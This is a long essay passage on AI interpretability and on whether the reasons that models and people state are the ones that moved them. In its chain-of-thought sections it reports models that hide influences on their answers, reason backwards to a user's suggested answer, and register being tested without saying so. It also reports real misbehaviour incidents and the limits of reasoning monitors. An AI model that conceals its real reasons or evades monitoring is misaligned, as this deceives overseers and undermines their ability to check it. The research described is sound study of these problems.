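1. It turns each number into a point on a circle, and stores the point's coordinates, which are the cosine and sine of an angle. It uses five circles. On the first, each increase of 1 moves the point by 14/113 of a full turn, so 55 lies at 293 degrees and 71 at 287. On the others the step is 35, 41, 42 or 52 parts in 113.
2. It combines the two points into one whose angle is the sum of theirs. It holds only coordinates, so it uses two identities from school trigonometry: cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. On the first circle the new point lies at 580 degrees, which is the same as 220.
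3. It compares this point with the position of every possible answer, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for a perfect match and lower for anything else. The number 13 lies at 220 degrees, so it scores 1.
4. It adds up the scores from the five circles and picks the number with the highest total.

The last step shows why one circle isn't enough. On the first circle 21 lies only 3 degrees from 13, and scores 0.998. On the second it lies almost opposite and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 13 gets a total of 5 and 21 gets about 1.4. (In the real network some circles count for more than others.)

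Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation on the network itself. A formula with just these five circles accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula for a single circle, and replacing those neurons with their formulas did not change the network's accuracy. Removing any one of the five circles from the scores made the error much larger. Removing everything except the five made it 70 per cent smaller, which suggests that the rest was noise.

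This network has roughly 227,000 weights, all set by training, and nobody assigned any of them a meaning. But a person with a calculator can now follow its reasoning from the two input numbers to the answer, and say how the answer would change if one of the numbers did. Trained networks are therefore not always essentially opaque.

This is only one example, and a favourable one, because the task has one exact rule and mathematicians have known the trigonometry for centuries. Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual effort, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. The 7-billion-weight model discussed earlier is about 30,000 times as large as this network.

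Researchers also can't assume that another network trained on this task works the same way. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that transformers may learn either of two algorithms for it. One resembles reading a clock. The other, which they named "Pizza", uses the midpoint between the two points on the circle. Both give the right answers, so researchers could hardly distinguish them using LIME or SHAP.

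The study also helped to explain the training. Nanda and colleagues measured how much of the circle method was present in copies of the network saved during training. The method built up between about the 1,400th and 9,400th passes, while the network still failed on new sums. A penalty on large weights then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums rose sharply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a later theory, in which memorising and general circuits compete, correctly predicted new effects, such as networks that lose the general method again. But the 2023 study gave no way to predict when the jump in accuracy would come.

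### Tracing one answer through a large model

The neurons of a large language model are harder to interpret than those of the adding network. Many of them seem to respond to several unrelated things, like the units that stored the sum and the difference of a child's weight and kidney scores.

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a way around this. *Circuit Tracing*, by Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The researchers proceed as follows:

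- They train a second network to imitate the model's neurons. At each layer it receives the same numbers as the neurons and has to reproduce their output. It has far more units than the model has neurons, 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but training penalises it for using many at once. As a result each unit, called a *feature*, tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.
- They put the features in place of the neurons. The result is a *replacement model*. It is a rough copy: for one smaller model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original only about half the time.
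- They patch the copy for one particular prompt. At every layer they add back whatever the features got wrong. They also fix the model's *attention*, the part that decides which earlier tokens to draw on, to what it was in the original. The patched copy then gives exactly the original's output.
- They calculate how strongly each active feature pushes each later one, drop the weak links, and draw the rest as a diagram, the *attribution graph*. To name a feature, they look at the texts that activate it.

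In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, the input activated features for Texas, which combined with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin". They checked this in the original model by replacing the Texas features with those for California. The answer changed to "Sacramento", which showed that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step.

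Another prompt is closer to the pharmacist's problem. It described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and the model had to pick one other symptom to ask about. It picked disturbed vision. On the graph, her symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect eyesight, although the prompt never mentioned it. When researchers suppressed those features, the model's answer changed to loss of appetite, which would suit a gallbladder problem. A doctor could recognise and assess this reasoning.

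Willison (2025) highlights the finding that a network used similar circuits to process the same prompt in three languages. This suggests that some features represent ideas, not just words.

The published cases are the successes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, a figure based on the researchers' own judgement rather than measured accuracy. The paper adds that even its successful cases capture only a small part of what the model does. The patches have no labels, so whatever passes through them stays unexplained. The graphs also take the attention as given, so they can't show why the model drew on one token and not another. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced free software for making such graphs, says that they "(partially)" reveal the model's steps.

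According to Anthropic's summary of the two papers, a person also needed a few hours to understand the circuits in a graph for a prompt of only tens of words. Each graph explains one answer to one prompt, much like Creel's record of a single run. If the hospital had a graph for the 240-milligram dose, its pharmacist might see that the kidney values lowered it, but would learn little about the next child's dose.

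### Can people read the neurons directly?

A replacement model is also a large trained network, and its features may not be the units that the original uses. Reading the original's neurons would be simpler. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that a description using neurons can be as sparse as one using learned features, and traces circuits directly on the neurons.

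In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of the field had misjudged neurons. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers, including Cammarata, concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons. He now blames poor tools and flaws in early network designs. He thinks that neurons mostly start with one job and extend it to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

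Preliminary audits of an open language model, Qwen3-32B, suggested that about 90 per cent of neurons had one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models and standards differed. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing".

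In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model. Using only these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Distinguishing them from passages on closely related topics would presumably be harder. The paper acknowledges that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

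*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron looks muddled when judged by its inputs, because it responds to both the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, but in both cases it adds the name "John" to the output. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, so many of them have to be changed to make the model get the fact wrong. But most of those neurons represent something related to the fact, so people can still read it.

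If these findings hold up, they weaken the argument that nobody can tell what the numbers in a network stand for, but not the argument from size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its predictions almost as good. Larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

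Suppose every one of those 286,000 neurons had a clear label, and a person read one label every ten seconds. Reading the labels for one token would take about 20 weeks of full-time work, and for a page of 400 tokens about 159 years. This is far less time than checking each multiplication would take, but the person would still not learn how the neurons work together.

### The turn away from complete explanation

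On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

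One reason is that a complete account has proved difficult. Another is that the work is urgent. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what it does. Models have also misbehaved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems, and investigators want to know what led to them.

Nanda, who had reverse-engineered the adding network, made a similar change a year earlier. He and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes their team's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems whose solution would make AI safer.

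The two teams judged that other work was a better use of the next year or two. Their decisions don't prove that large networks are essentially opaque, because neither team found a feature that people are unable to understand. Still, these teams were among the people best placed to explain a large model completely, and they hadn't managed it.

Anthropic's team finds it more tractable to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a list of the model's internal numbers into a written description. The second produces an estimate of those numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the estimate is close to the original numbers, so the description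 has to carry information about them.

In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method indicated that the model sometimes registered that it was being tested without saying so. The researchers supported this finding with independent methods. They needed to because the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, so a description could contain a false sentence and still help the second copy rebuild the numbers. The translator is also as opaque as the model it translates. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools every day, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

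### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

People may be able to learn some of what a strong network has learned even if they can't yet trace its reasoning. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

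To choose a move, AlphaZero uses a network to guide a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play that it preferred with lines that it rejected, and looked for a pattern of activity in the network that was consistently stronger along the preferred line. They treated each such pattern as a possible concept, and then filtered the candidates twice:

- *Could another network learn it?* They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
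- *Was it new?* They kept a concept only if they could build it more accurately out of patterns from AlphaZero's games than out of patterns from games between strong human players. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

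| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles shown over all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four grandmasters improved, but each attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage. The percentages work out to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it, and the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before. The study had no comparison group of players who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style or from easier puzzles in the last round. The researchers did make that comparison with the student networks, which learned more from positions that illustrated the concept than from random ones.

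The players' comments are in some ways more informative than the scores. In one position, a grandmaster made the natural move, bringing the bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, and in one continuation this let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. After seeing the line, the grandmaster could explain why the provocation was "clever". This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of the four afterwards.

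Another concept involved gaining space while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a later puzzle. Schut and colleagues conclude that this player had not learned the concept.

They also conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond what people know but is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That is a fair reading for the concepts they tested, and it counts against the idea that whatever a network learns without human examples must be alien to us. But the filters selected for concepts that another learner could pick up quickly from a few examples, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn in a similar test.

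A grandmaster who learns one of AlphaZero's concepts has recovered only a small part of its reasoning. The player can find some of the same moves and explain why they are good but, as with Kaplan's fast games, that doesn't show how AlphaZero chose them. AlphaZero's choice also depended on a search through many positions and on everything else in the network, while the grandmaster saw only the concept's examples and a few lines from the search.

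This may be enough for a chess player, who can see from the board whether the move was good. But even if the pharmacist learned to predict when the network would lower a dose, she would still need evidence about kidneys and the drug to know whether the lower dose was right.

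## Are the reasons that experts and models state the ones that moved them?

A pharmacist who wonders why a dose is so low can also ask. A doctor or a language model will usually give a reason, and another specialist can assess it. But the stated reason may not be what led to the dose. Psychologists have studied this problem in people since the 1970s, and researchers have recently run similar experiments on language models.

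### How people explain their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their best-known study, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly all of them denied it.

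In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". On average, pairs like this raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. Students nearly always remembered the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

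Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as an outsider would, rather than by remembering how they made it. To support this, they gave 152 students an extract from a John Updike novel, with or without certain descriptive passages. The passages made no measurable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but most students who had read them thought they had increased it. Students who hadn't read them predicted almost exactly the same effects.

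On this theory, people's explanations are accurate when the real cause is prominent and plausible. A doctor who lowers a dose because the patient has weak kidneys will probably say so, because that is a textbook reason. But a doctor who was influenced by the patient's accent will probably give a textbook reason too. If so, stated reasons are least reliable when a patient would most want to know the real reason.

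These studies can't show how often everyday explanations are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also objects that the stockings study tests the wrong thing. The stockings' position influenced the shoppers' thinking but wasn't part of it, so a shopper might accurately report that one pair had seemed softer without knowing why. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it is less helpful to a patient who wants to know whether her accent made a difference.

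### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when a particular person gives reasons that could not have led to their choice. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times in each session, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

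Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. The figure was no more than 26 per cent even when it included people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Most people explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, which can't have been why they chose the other one. Others gave what must have been their original reason, such as a woman's smile, while holding a picture of a woman who wasn't smiling.

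Independent raters found no difference in length, detail, emotion or confidence between the explanations that followed swaps and those that followed genuine choices. A listener could not have used these qualities to tell which explanations were invented.

Researchers have since found the same effect with other choices. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) secretly swapped the jams and teas that shoppers had chosen, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* describes experiments in which people watched films of mock crimes, picked the culprit from a line-up, and then had to justify identifying a person they had not picked.

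But participants may notice more than they admit. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) measured the pupils of people who were looking at swapped pictures. Pupils widen with surprise, and they widened at the swaps whether or not the person reported anything. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Perhaps many of the earlier participants had noticed the swap but were too polite or too unsure to object. If so, they were less blind to their own choices than Johansson and colleagues thought, though they still gave fluent reasons for choices they hadn't made.

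### Do professionals know their own reasons?

The evidence is mixed on whether professionals know the reasons for their decisions better than people know the reasons for their taste in faces. They might be expected to, because professionals have to give reasons for their decisions, while nobody is trained to defend their taste in faces. Most of the evidence comes from small studies with different designs from the research on faces.

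In 1972, Paul Slovic and two colleagues asked 13 stockbrokers to judge companies' shares. They estimated how much each item of information had counted in the brokers' judgments, using the kind of linear model that Goldberg fitted to clinicians, and compared these estimates with the weights the brokers said they had given. The more experienced brokers tended to describe their own weighting less accurately. This would fit the Dreyfus brothers' view that experts stop using the rules they once learned, but 13 brokers are too few to settle it.

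*Simply criminal* reports a study in which burglars identified the reasons for their judgements more accurately. They judged whether houses were occupied, and most of them correctly named the cue that mattered most in their own judgements. The cue that best predicted the burglars' judgements was whether there was a vehicle outside, which is the sort of prominent and plausible cause that Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report correctly.

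In 2006, Itiel Dror and colleagues tested whether information about a case could sway fingerprint examiners. They gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. The examiners didn't recognise the prints. The researchers said that the prints came from a famous case in which the FBI had matched the wrong man, but told the examiners to ignore this and judge only the prints. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original verdict. An examiner can always defend a verdict by pointing to ridges in the print, so a colleague who assessed that defence might never learn that information about the case had changed the verdict.

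### Reasoning written before the answer

The shoppers and the face-choosers explained their choices after making them. In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report their thoughts more reliably if they speak them aloud while working on a problem. Many language models now do something similar. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, modern reasoning models generate an explicit *chain of thought* before answering.

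A chain of thought is text that the model can build on as it writes. Suppose a model is recommending a dose for the child with weak kidneys. It might write that 20 kilograms times 15 milligrams is 300, that the dose should be a fifth lower because of the weak kidneys, and that this gives 240. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use the "300" it has just written to calculate the 240. The written reasoning can therefore be one of the causes of the answer, unlike a post-hoc explanation from LIME or SHAP.

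But the model may not use what it has written. It could have arrived at 240 before it wrote the first word, in a way that the text doesn't describe.

Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that the model described its own method wrongly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes two parallel routes through the network. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other works out only that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The model combines the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

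The researchers found that the network adds 36 and 59 by a method other than carrying the 1, though carrying would also work. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, while training gave it a different way to add. Like the student's remark that Tide is the best-known detergent, the model's explanation reflects common knowledge about how such answers come about.

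In another of the paper's examples, the model wrote its steps before its answer. The researchers asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that someone had got 4 by hand. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, and that 5 times 0.8 is 4. Their diagram of the network's activity showed that the model had worked backwards from 4, picking 0.8 because it would lead to that answer. The cosine isn't 0.8 in either radians or degrees, so anyone with a calculator could have caught the false step without looking inside the network.

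### How often do models leave out an influence?

Tracing a single answer through a network takes hours, so most researchers use a quicker test that resembles Nisbett and Wilson's. They add something to the question that should not affect the answer, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the chain of thought mentions the addition. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) focuses on the ability to detect such influences from the written reasoning.

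In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. They looked only at cases in which a model chose the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and another reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, in 39 per cent. Claude wrote longer chains of thought on average when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to a lack of space.

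These figures probably make written reasoning look worse than it is for difficult problems. A model can follow a professor's tip without any calculation, so it doesn't need to write about it. Later in 2025 the evaluation organisation METR used hints that took several steps to decipher, and found that models almost always wrote those steps out. But a model may still leave out some of its reasons when it needs to write to reach an answer. For example, it may need to write out a sum but not mention what made it choose one of the numbers. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, at three levels of dependence on the written reasoning.

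Models are also getting better at reasoning without a written chain of thought. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) examined how this ability depends on the way developers build and train a model in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study published in November. One of the main influences was *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and at one quarter its perplexity would be 4. Models with lower perplexity after their initial training on text reasoned better without a chain of thought, and some changes to a model's architecture also helped.

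Developers also aim for lower perplexity in that initial training, so the ability tends to grow as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link and asks leading developers to publish their own figures. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra model already reasons less in visible text. Wang and colleagues also found that later stages of training can make models better at controlling what their chain of thought shows.

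They rightly call their measures imperfect proxies, because a model that can add without writing out the steps might still describe accurately how it did so. But if the model can reach the answer without the text, readers have less reason to think that the text produced the answer.

### A sound argument and the actual cause

People who ask whether a stated reason is a good one may want to check whether the argument is *sound*, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. They may instead want to check whether the argument produced the decision.

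The pharmacist can confirm the child's dose by checking the model's argument. If its premises about the usual rate, the child's kidneys and the reduction for weak kidneys are all true, then 240 milligrams is right, even if the model copied the figure from another patient's file. She can check all three premises herself. But she can't assume that the model will adjust correctly for the next child, so she has to check that argument as well.

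A refusal can pass the same check and still be unjust. Suppose a bank's rules allow it to refuse anyone whose repayments would exceed 40 per cent of their income, and 200 applicants are above that limit, 100 with local-sounding names and 100 with foreign-sounding names. The bank refuses 50 of the first group and 90 of the second. Each of the 140 people refused receives a letter with the same argument: the bank may refuse applicants above the limit, you are above the limit, so the bank may refuse you. The argument is sound in every case, but if the bank had treated the second group like the first, about 40 more people in it would have received a loan, and nobody can tell from the letters which 40.

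The bank's treatment of comparable people shows that its stated reason was not the real one. American courts use such comparisons. Since 1986, a prosecutor accused of excluding a potential juror because of race has had to give a reason other than race. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the Supreme Court asked whether the prosecutors' reasons for striking black jurors also applied to white jurors whom they had kept. Several did, and the Court concluded that the reasons were a pretext.

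This kind of check is easier to do on a model than on a person. The bank's auditors can change only the name on an application and run the model a thousand times, but a loan officer would recognise the file by the second or third copy. However, the auditors find only the influences they think to test for, and an applicant's address can reveal as much as a name.

### Is it unfair to ask more of machines?

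In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that we already expect too much of machines. They use psychological evidence of the kind above to argue that people are "frequently mistaken about their real (internal) motivations and processing logic". Society nevertheless accepts a judge's or a doctor's reasons without asking how neurons produced them, so Zerilli and colleagues consider it a double standard to demand a description of a program's inner workings. They think a program should explain its decisions the way people do, in terms of something like beliefs and goals.

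Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 with a defence of the double standard, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. They discuss automated transport as an example. One reason to agree with them is that everyone has some idea of how a tired or distracted driver goes wrong, but few people would have guessed that an image classifier might recognise wolves by the snow. Another is that a model that fifty banks use repeats the same mistake at all of them, while a prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants who come to her desk.

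Zerilli and colleagues are persuasive about the first kind of check, whether an argument is sound, because a peer can assess that in the same way whoever wrote the argument. Their comparison is weaker when the check is on what actually caused a decision. The experiments show that people's stated reasons are poor evidence of what moved them, and the Supreme Court did not simply accept the reasons the prosecutors gave. The experimental findings are a reason to test people more carefully rather than to test machines less.

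### Do stated reasons bind later decisions?

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people often get their reasons wrong but denies that this makes them as opaque as machines. He argues that when people give a reason, they also commit themselves to it. A manager who says that she rejected a job applicant for lack of experience can expect criticism if she hires somebody equally inexperienced the next day. To avoid that, she will try to act as if experience had been her reason all along, so the reason she gave may come to guide her later decisions even if it didn't guide the first.

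Choice-blindness experiments provide some support for this. Peters describes a follow-up in which people who had defended the wrong face tended to choose it when they saw the same pair again. In another study, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about their own political opinions. Many accepted the altered opinion, and those who had given reasons for it were more likely to still hold it a week later. Taya, Gupta and colleagues also note that people can come to prefer the option they were wrongly given (*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 2014).

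Peters argues that the usual explanation programs, by contrast, have no such influence. If LIME attributes a prediction about reoffending to a defendant's age when the network used ethnicity, the network will go on using ethnicity.

Peters acknowledges that his argument offers little to the applicant whom the manager has already rejected, since the manager's later consistency doesn't change why she turned him down. He also infers that people mostly live up to their reasons, because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But inconsistency is hard to see when no two cases are the same. According to The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic*, the psychologist Mandeep Dhami sent more than 80 magistrates 27 invented bail cases, plus duplicates of seven of them with only the name changed. Only a third of the magistrates made the same decision on every duplicate as on its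 original, though the magistrates were highly confident in their decisions.

This result is less bad than it sounds, because a magistrate with an 85 per cent chance of repeating each decision would have only about a 32 per cent chance (0.85⁷) of repeating all seven. The study also did not directly test Peters's claim, which would require comparing magistrates who gave reasons the first time with magistrates who did not.

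Peters's claim that explanations cannot influence the system they explain is no longer true in general. He was writing about systems in which one program decides and another explains. In a current language model, the same network does both, and what it writes can affect what it does next. If it rejects an applicant and writes that two years' experience is too little, that sentence is still part of its input when it reads the next CV in the same conversation. It may well apply the same standard, for much the same reason that it could use the "300" in the dose calculation.

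The influence normally ends with the conversation, because writing a reason doesn't change the model's weights. A developer can extend it by saving earlier decisions and including them in later prompts. The manager, by contrast, remembers what she said on Monday, and her colleagues may too.

Researchers have also tested whether models' stated reasons fit their other answers. In 2025 Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models questions such as whether one river is longer than another, then asked again with the rivers swapped. Models sometimes contradicted themselves by answering yes to both or no to both, and supported each answer with a plausible argument. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13 per cent of the question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning did so on only 0.04 per cent, so contradictions this obvious had already become rare in the better models.

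A stricter test is whether someone who reads a model's reasoning can predict its answers to related questions. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) applies this test to models trained to write shorter chains of thought. Across seven tasks, the models still acknowledged biasing influences about as often as before, but their reasoning mostly became a worse guide to their answers to related questions. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method with the opposite effect. It encourages the chain of thought to keep as much information as possible about what the model then does, and it helped readers of the reasoning better predict the model's behaviour on three safety benchmarks.

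So developers can make a model's reasons more informative about its conduct by training it to act consistently with them, but they do this before the model has given any particular reason. The manager in Peters's example commits herself to the specific reason she gave the applicant. He can hold it against her if she breaks her word, whereas an applicant who catches a model contradicting itself has to complain to the bank.

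## Does essential opacity defeat the comparison with specialists?

If the child's father can reasonably accept a figure of 240 milligrams from a doctor whose reasons he cannot assess, it seems inconsistent for him to refuse the same figure from a network just because nobody can follow how the network reached it.

Amber Ross develops the comparison with specialists in detail. The main objection is that a doctor's reasoning is opaque only to outsiders, whereas a network's may be opaque to everyone.

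### Ross's blueprint

Ross thinks that the dispute over double standards has compared machines with the wrong people. We expect ordinary people who make important decisions to explain them in terms that most others can understand. We don't expect this of a structural engineer or a meteorologist, yet we rely on them when the stakes are highest, such as when a family has to decide whether to leave home before a hurricane. A ban on opaque reasoning in serious matters would exclude these experts as well as the machines. Ross therefore assumes that people should sometimes accept opacity, and asks when.

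She also argues that people want transparency mainly as a sign that something deserves their trust. A patient who understood everything the doctor understood would not need to trust the doctor. If other evidence could show that a network deserves trust, people could do without transparency.

From Hardwig's account of the layperson, Ross adapts three conditions for relying on an opaque model:

- Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale planned for the opaque model.
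- No transparent model could practically do it.
- Nobody can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time available. This has to be a real inability, and not a reluctance to pay for the work.

These conditions exclude more systems than one might expect. If the dosing network only multiplied a child's weight by 15 and subtracted a fifth for weak kidneys, a formula on a card could replace it. It might qualify if it used a pattern in the blood values that no formula captures, but only if its engineers had also seriously tried to build a transparent alternative. Ross cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who had never come across a high-stakes decision that needed an opaque model. Ross thinks many opaque systems already in use may fail the first condition.

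The three conditions are about when people might need an opaque model, and meeting them doesn't show that the model is any good. A network trained to predict lottery numbers would meet all three, since no person or transparent program can do this, but its predictions would be worthless. Ross looks for evidence of quality in two things that help laypeople judge human experts.

One is certification. Medical boards and bar associations vouch for their members and can strike them off. Ross lists several organisations drafting similar standards for AI, including the International Organization for Standardization. But she admits that people trust the older institutions because they have seen them work for a long time, while AI has a "short and checkered past". She tentatively suggests measuring a network's history in *epochs*, complete passes through its training data. This is the least convincing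 part of her proposal. A medical career is valuable as evidence because the patients keep changing, but a network goes through the same examples in every epoch.

Ross also suggests copying how independent experts support one another by agreeing. Developers could build several opaque models with different designs, train them on different data, and see whether they reach the same decision. She thinks there may be no better way to show that an opaque model is trustworthy.

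Ross ends with questions for anyone considering such a model. Could the decision seriously affect someone's welfare? If so, could a transparent process do the job as well and as fairly? If no transparent process could, do the benefits of success outweigh both the harm from failure and the harm from not doing the task at all? The harm from not doing the task would normally be a reason for using the model. Even if the model is used, Ross wants people to stay involved to make the value judgements and watch for bias.

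### The objection in premises

Medical boards consist largely of doctors, who can tell good medical reasoning from bad. Nobody could sit on a similar board for a network whose reasoning no human can follow. The objection to Ross develops this difference:

1. It is reasonable to defer to specialists because some accountable human can assess their reasons.
2. No human can assess the reasons behind the output of an essentially opaque model.
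3. The models in question are essentially opaque.
4. So the practice of deferring to specialists does not show that it is reasonable to defer to these models.

An accountable person is someone others can question, blame and, if necessary, dismiss. The conclusion is only that people's reliance on doctors and engineers does not give them a good reason to rely on an opaque model. They may have some other good reason to do so.

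### Koskinen on trust in science

Koskinen gives a version of this objection that concerns scientists instead of patients. Research teams, like the forty builders of the drug simulation, often produce results that no single member can vouch for. Koskinen finds that philosophers who study scientific collaboration widely accept that this kind of science is possible only because scientists trust one another. She calls this the *necessary trust view*.

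Trust here means more than reliance, because trust can be betrayed. A biologist relies on the laboratory freezer and loses her samples if it fails overnight, but the freezer does not betray her as a colleague who invents measurements does. Only someone who can answer for their actions can betray a person, so on this view scientists can trust colleagues but can only rely on freezers.

Scientists have to trust one another not to fake results or steal ideas. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt added that they also depend on one another's values. Suppose a pathologist is sorting cells for a cancer study. Counting doubtful cells as cancerous may lead to needless operations, while counting them as harmless may lead doctors to miss tumours. Colleagues who use her results have to trust that she struck an acceptable balance between these risks.

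Scientists have some basis for this trust because they train one another, review one another's papers and keep records that others can inspect. But these checks depend on honest reviewers and honest records, so they reduce the need for trust without removing it.

Depending on an instrument is also a case of depending on people, as long as somebody understands the instrument. A driver who crosses a bridge is trusting the engineers who built it. A biologist who doesn't know how her microscope works is trusting its designers, who do know and can defend their choices. The microscope's opacity is individual, because it is opaque to her but not to them.

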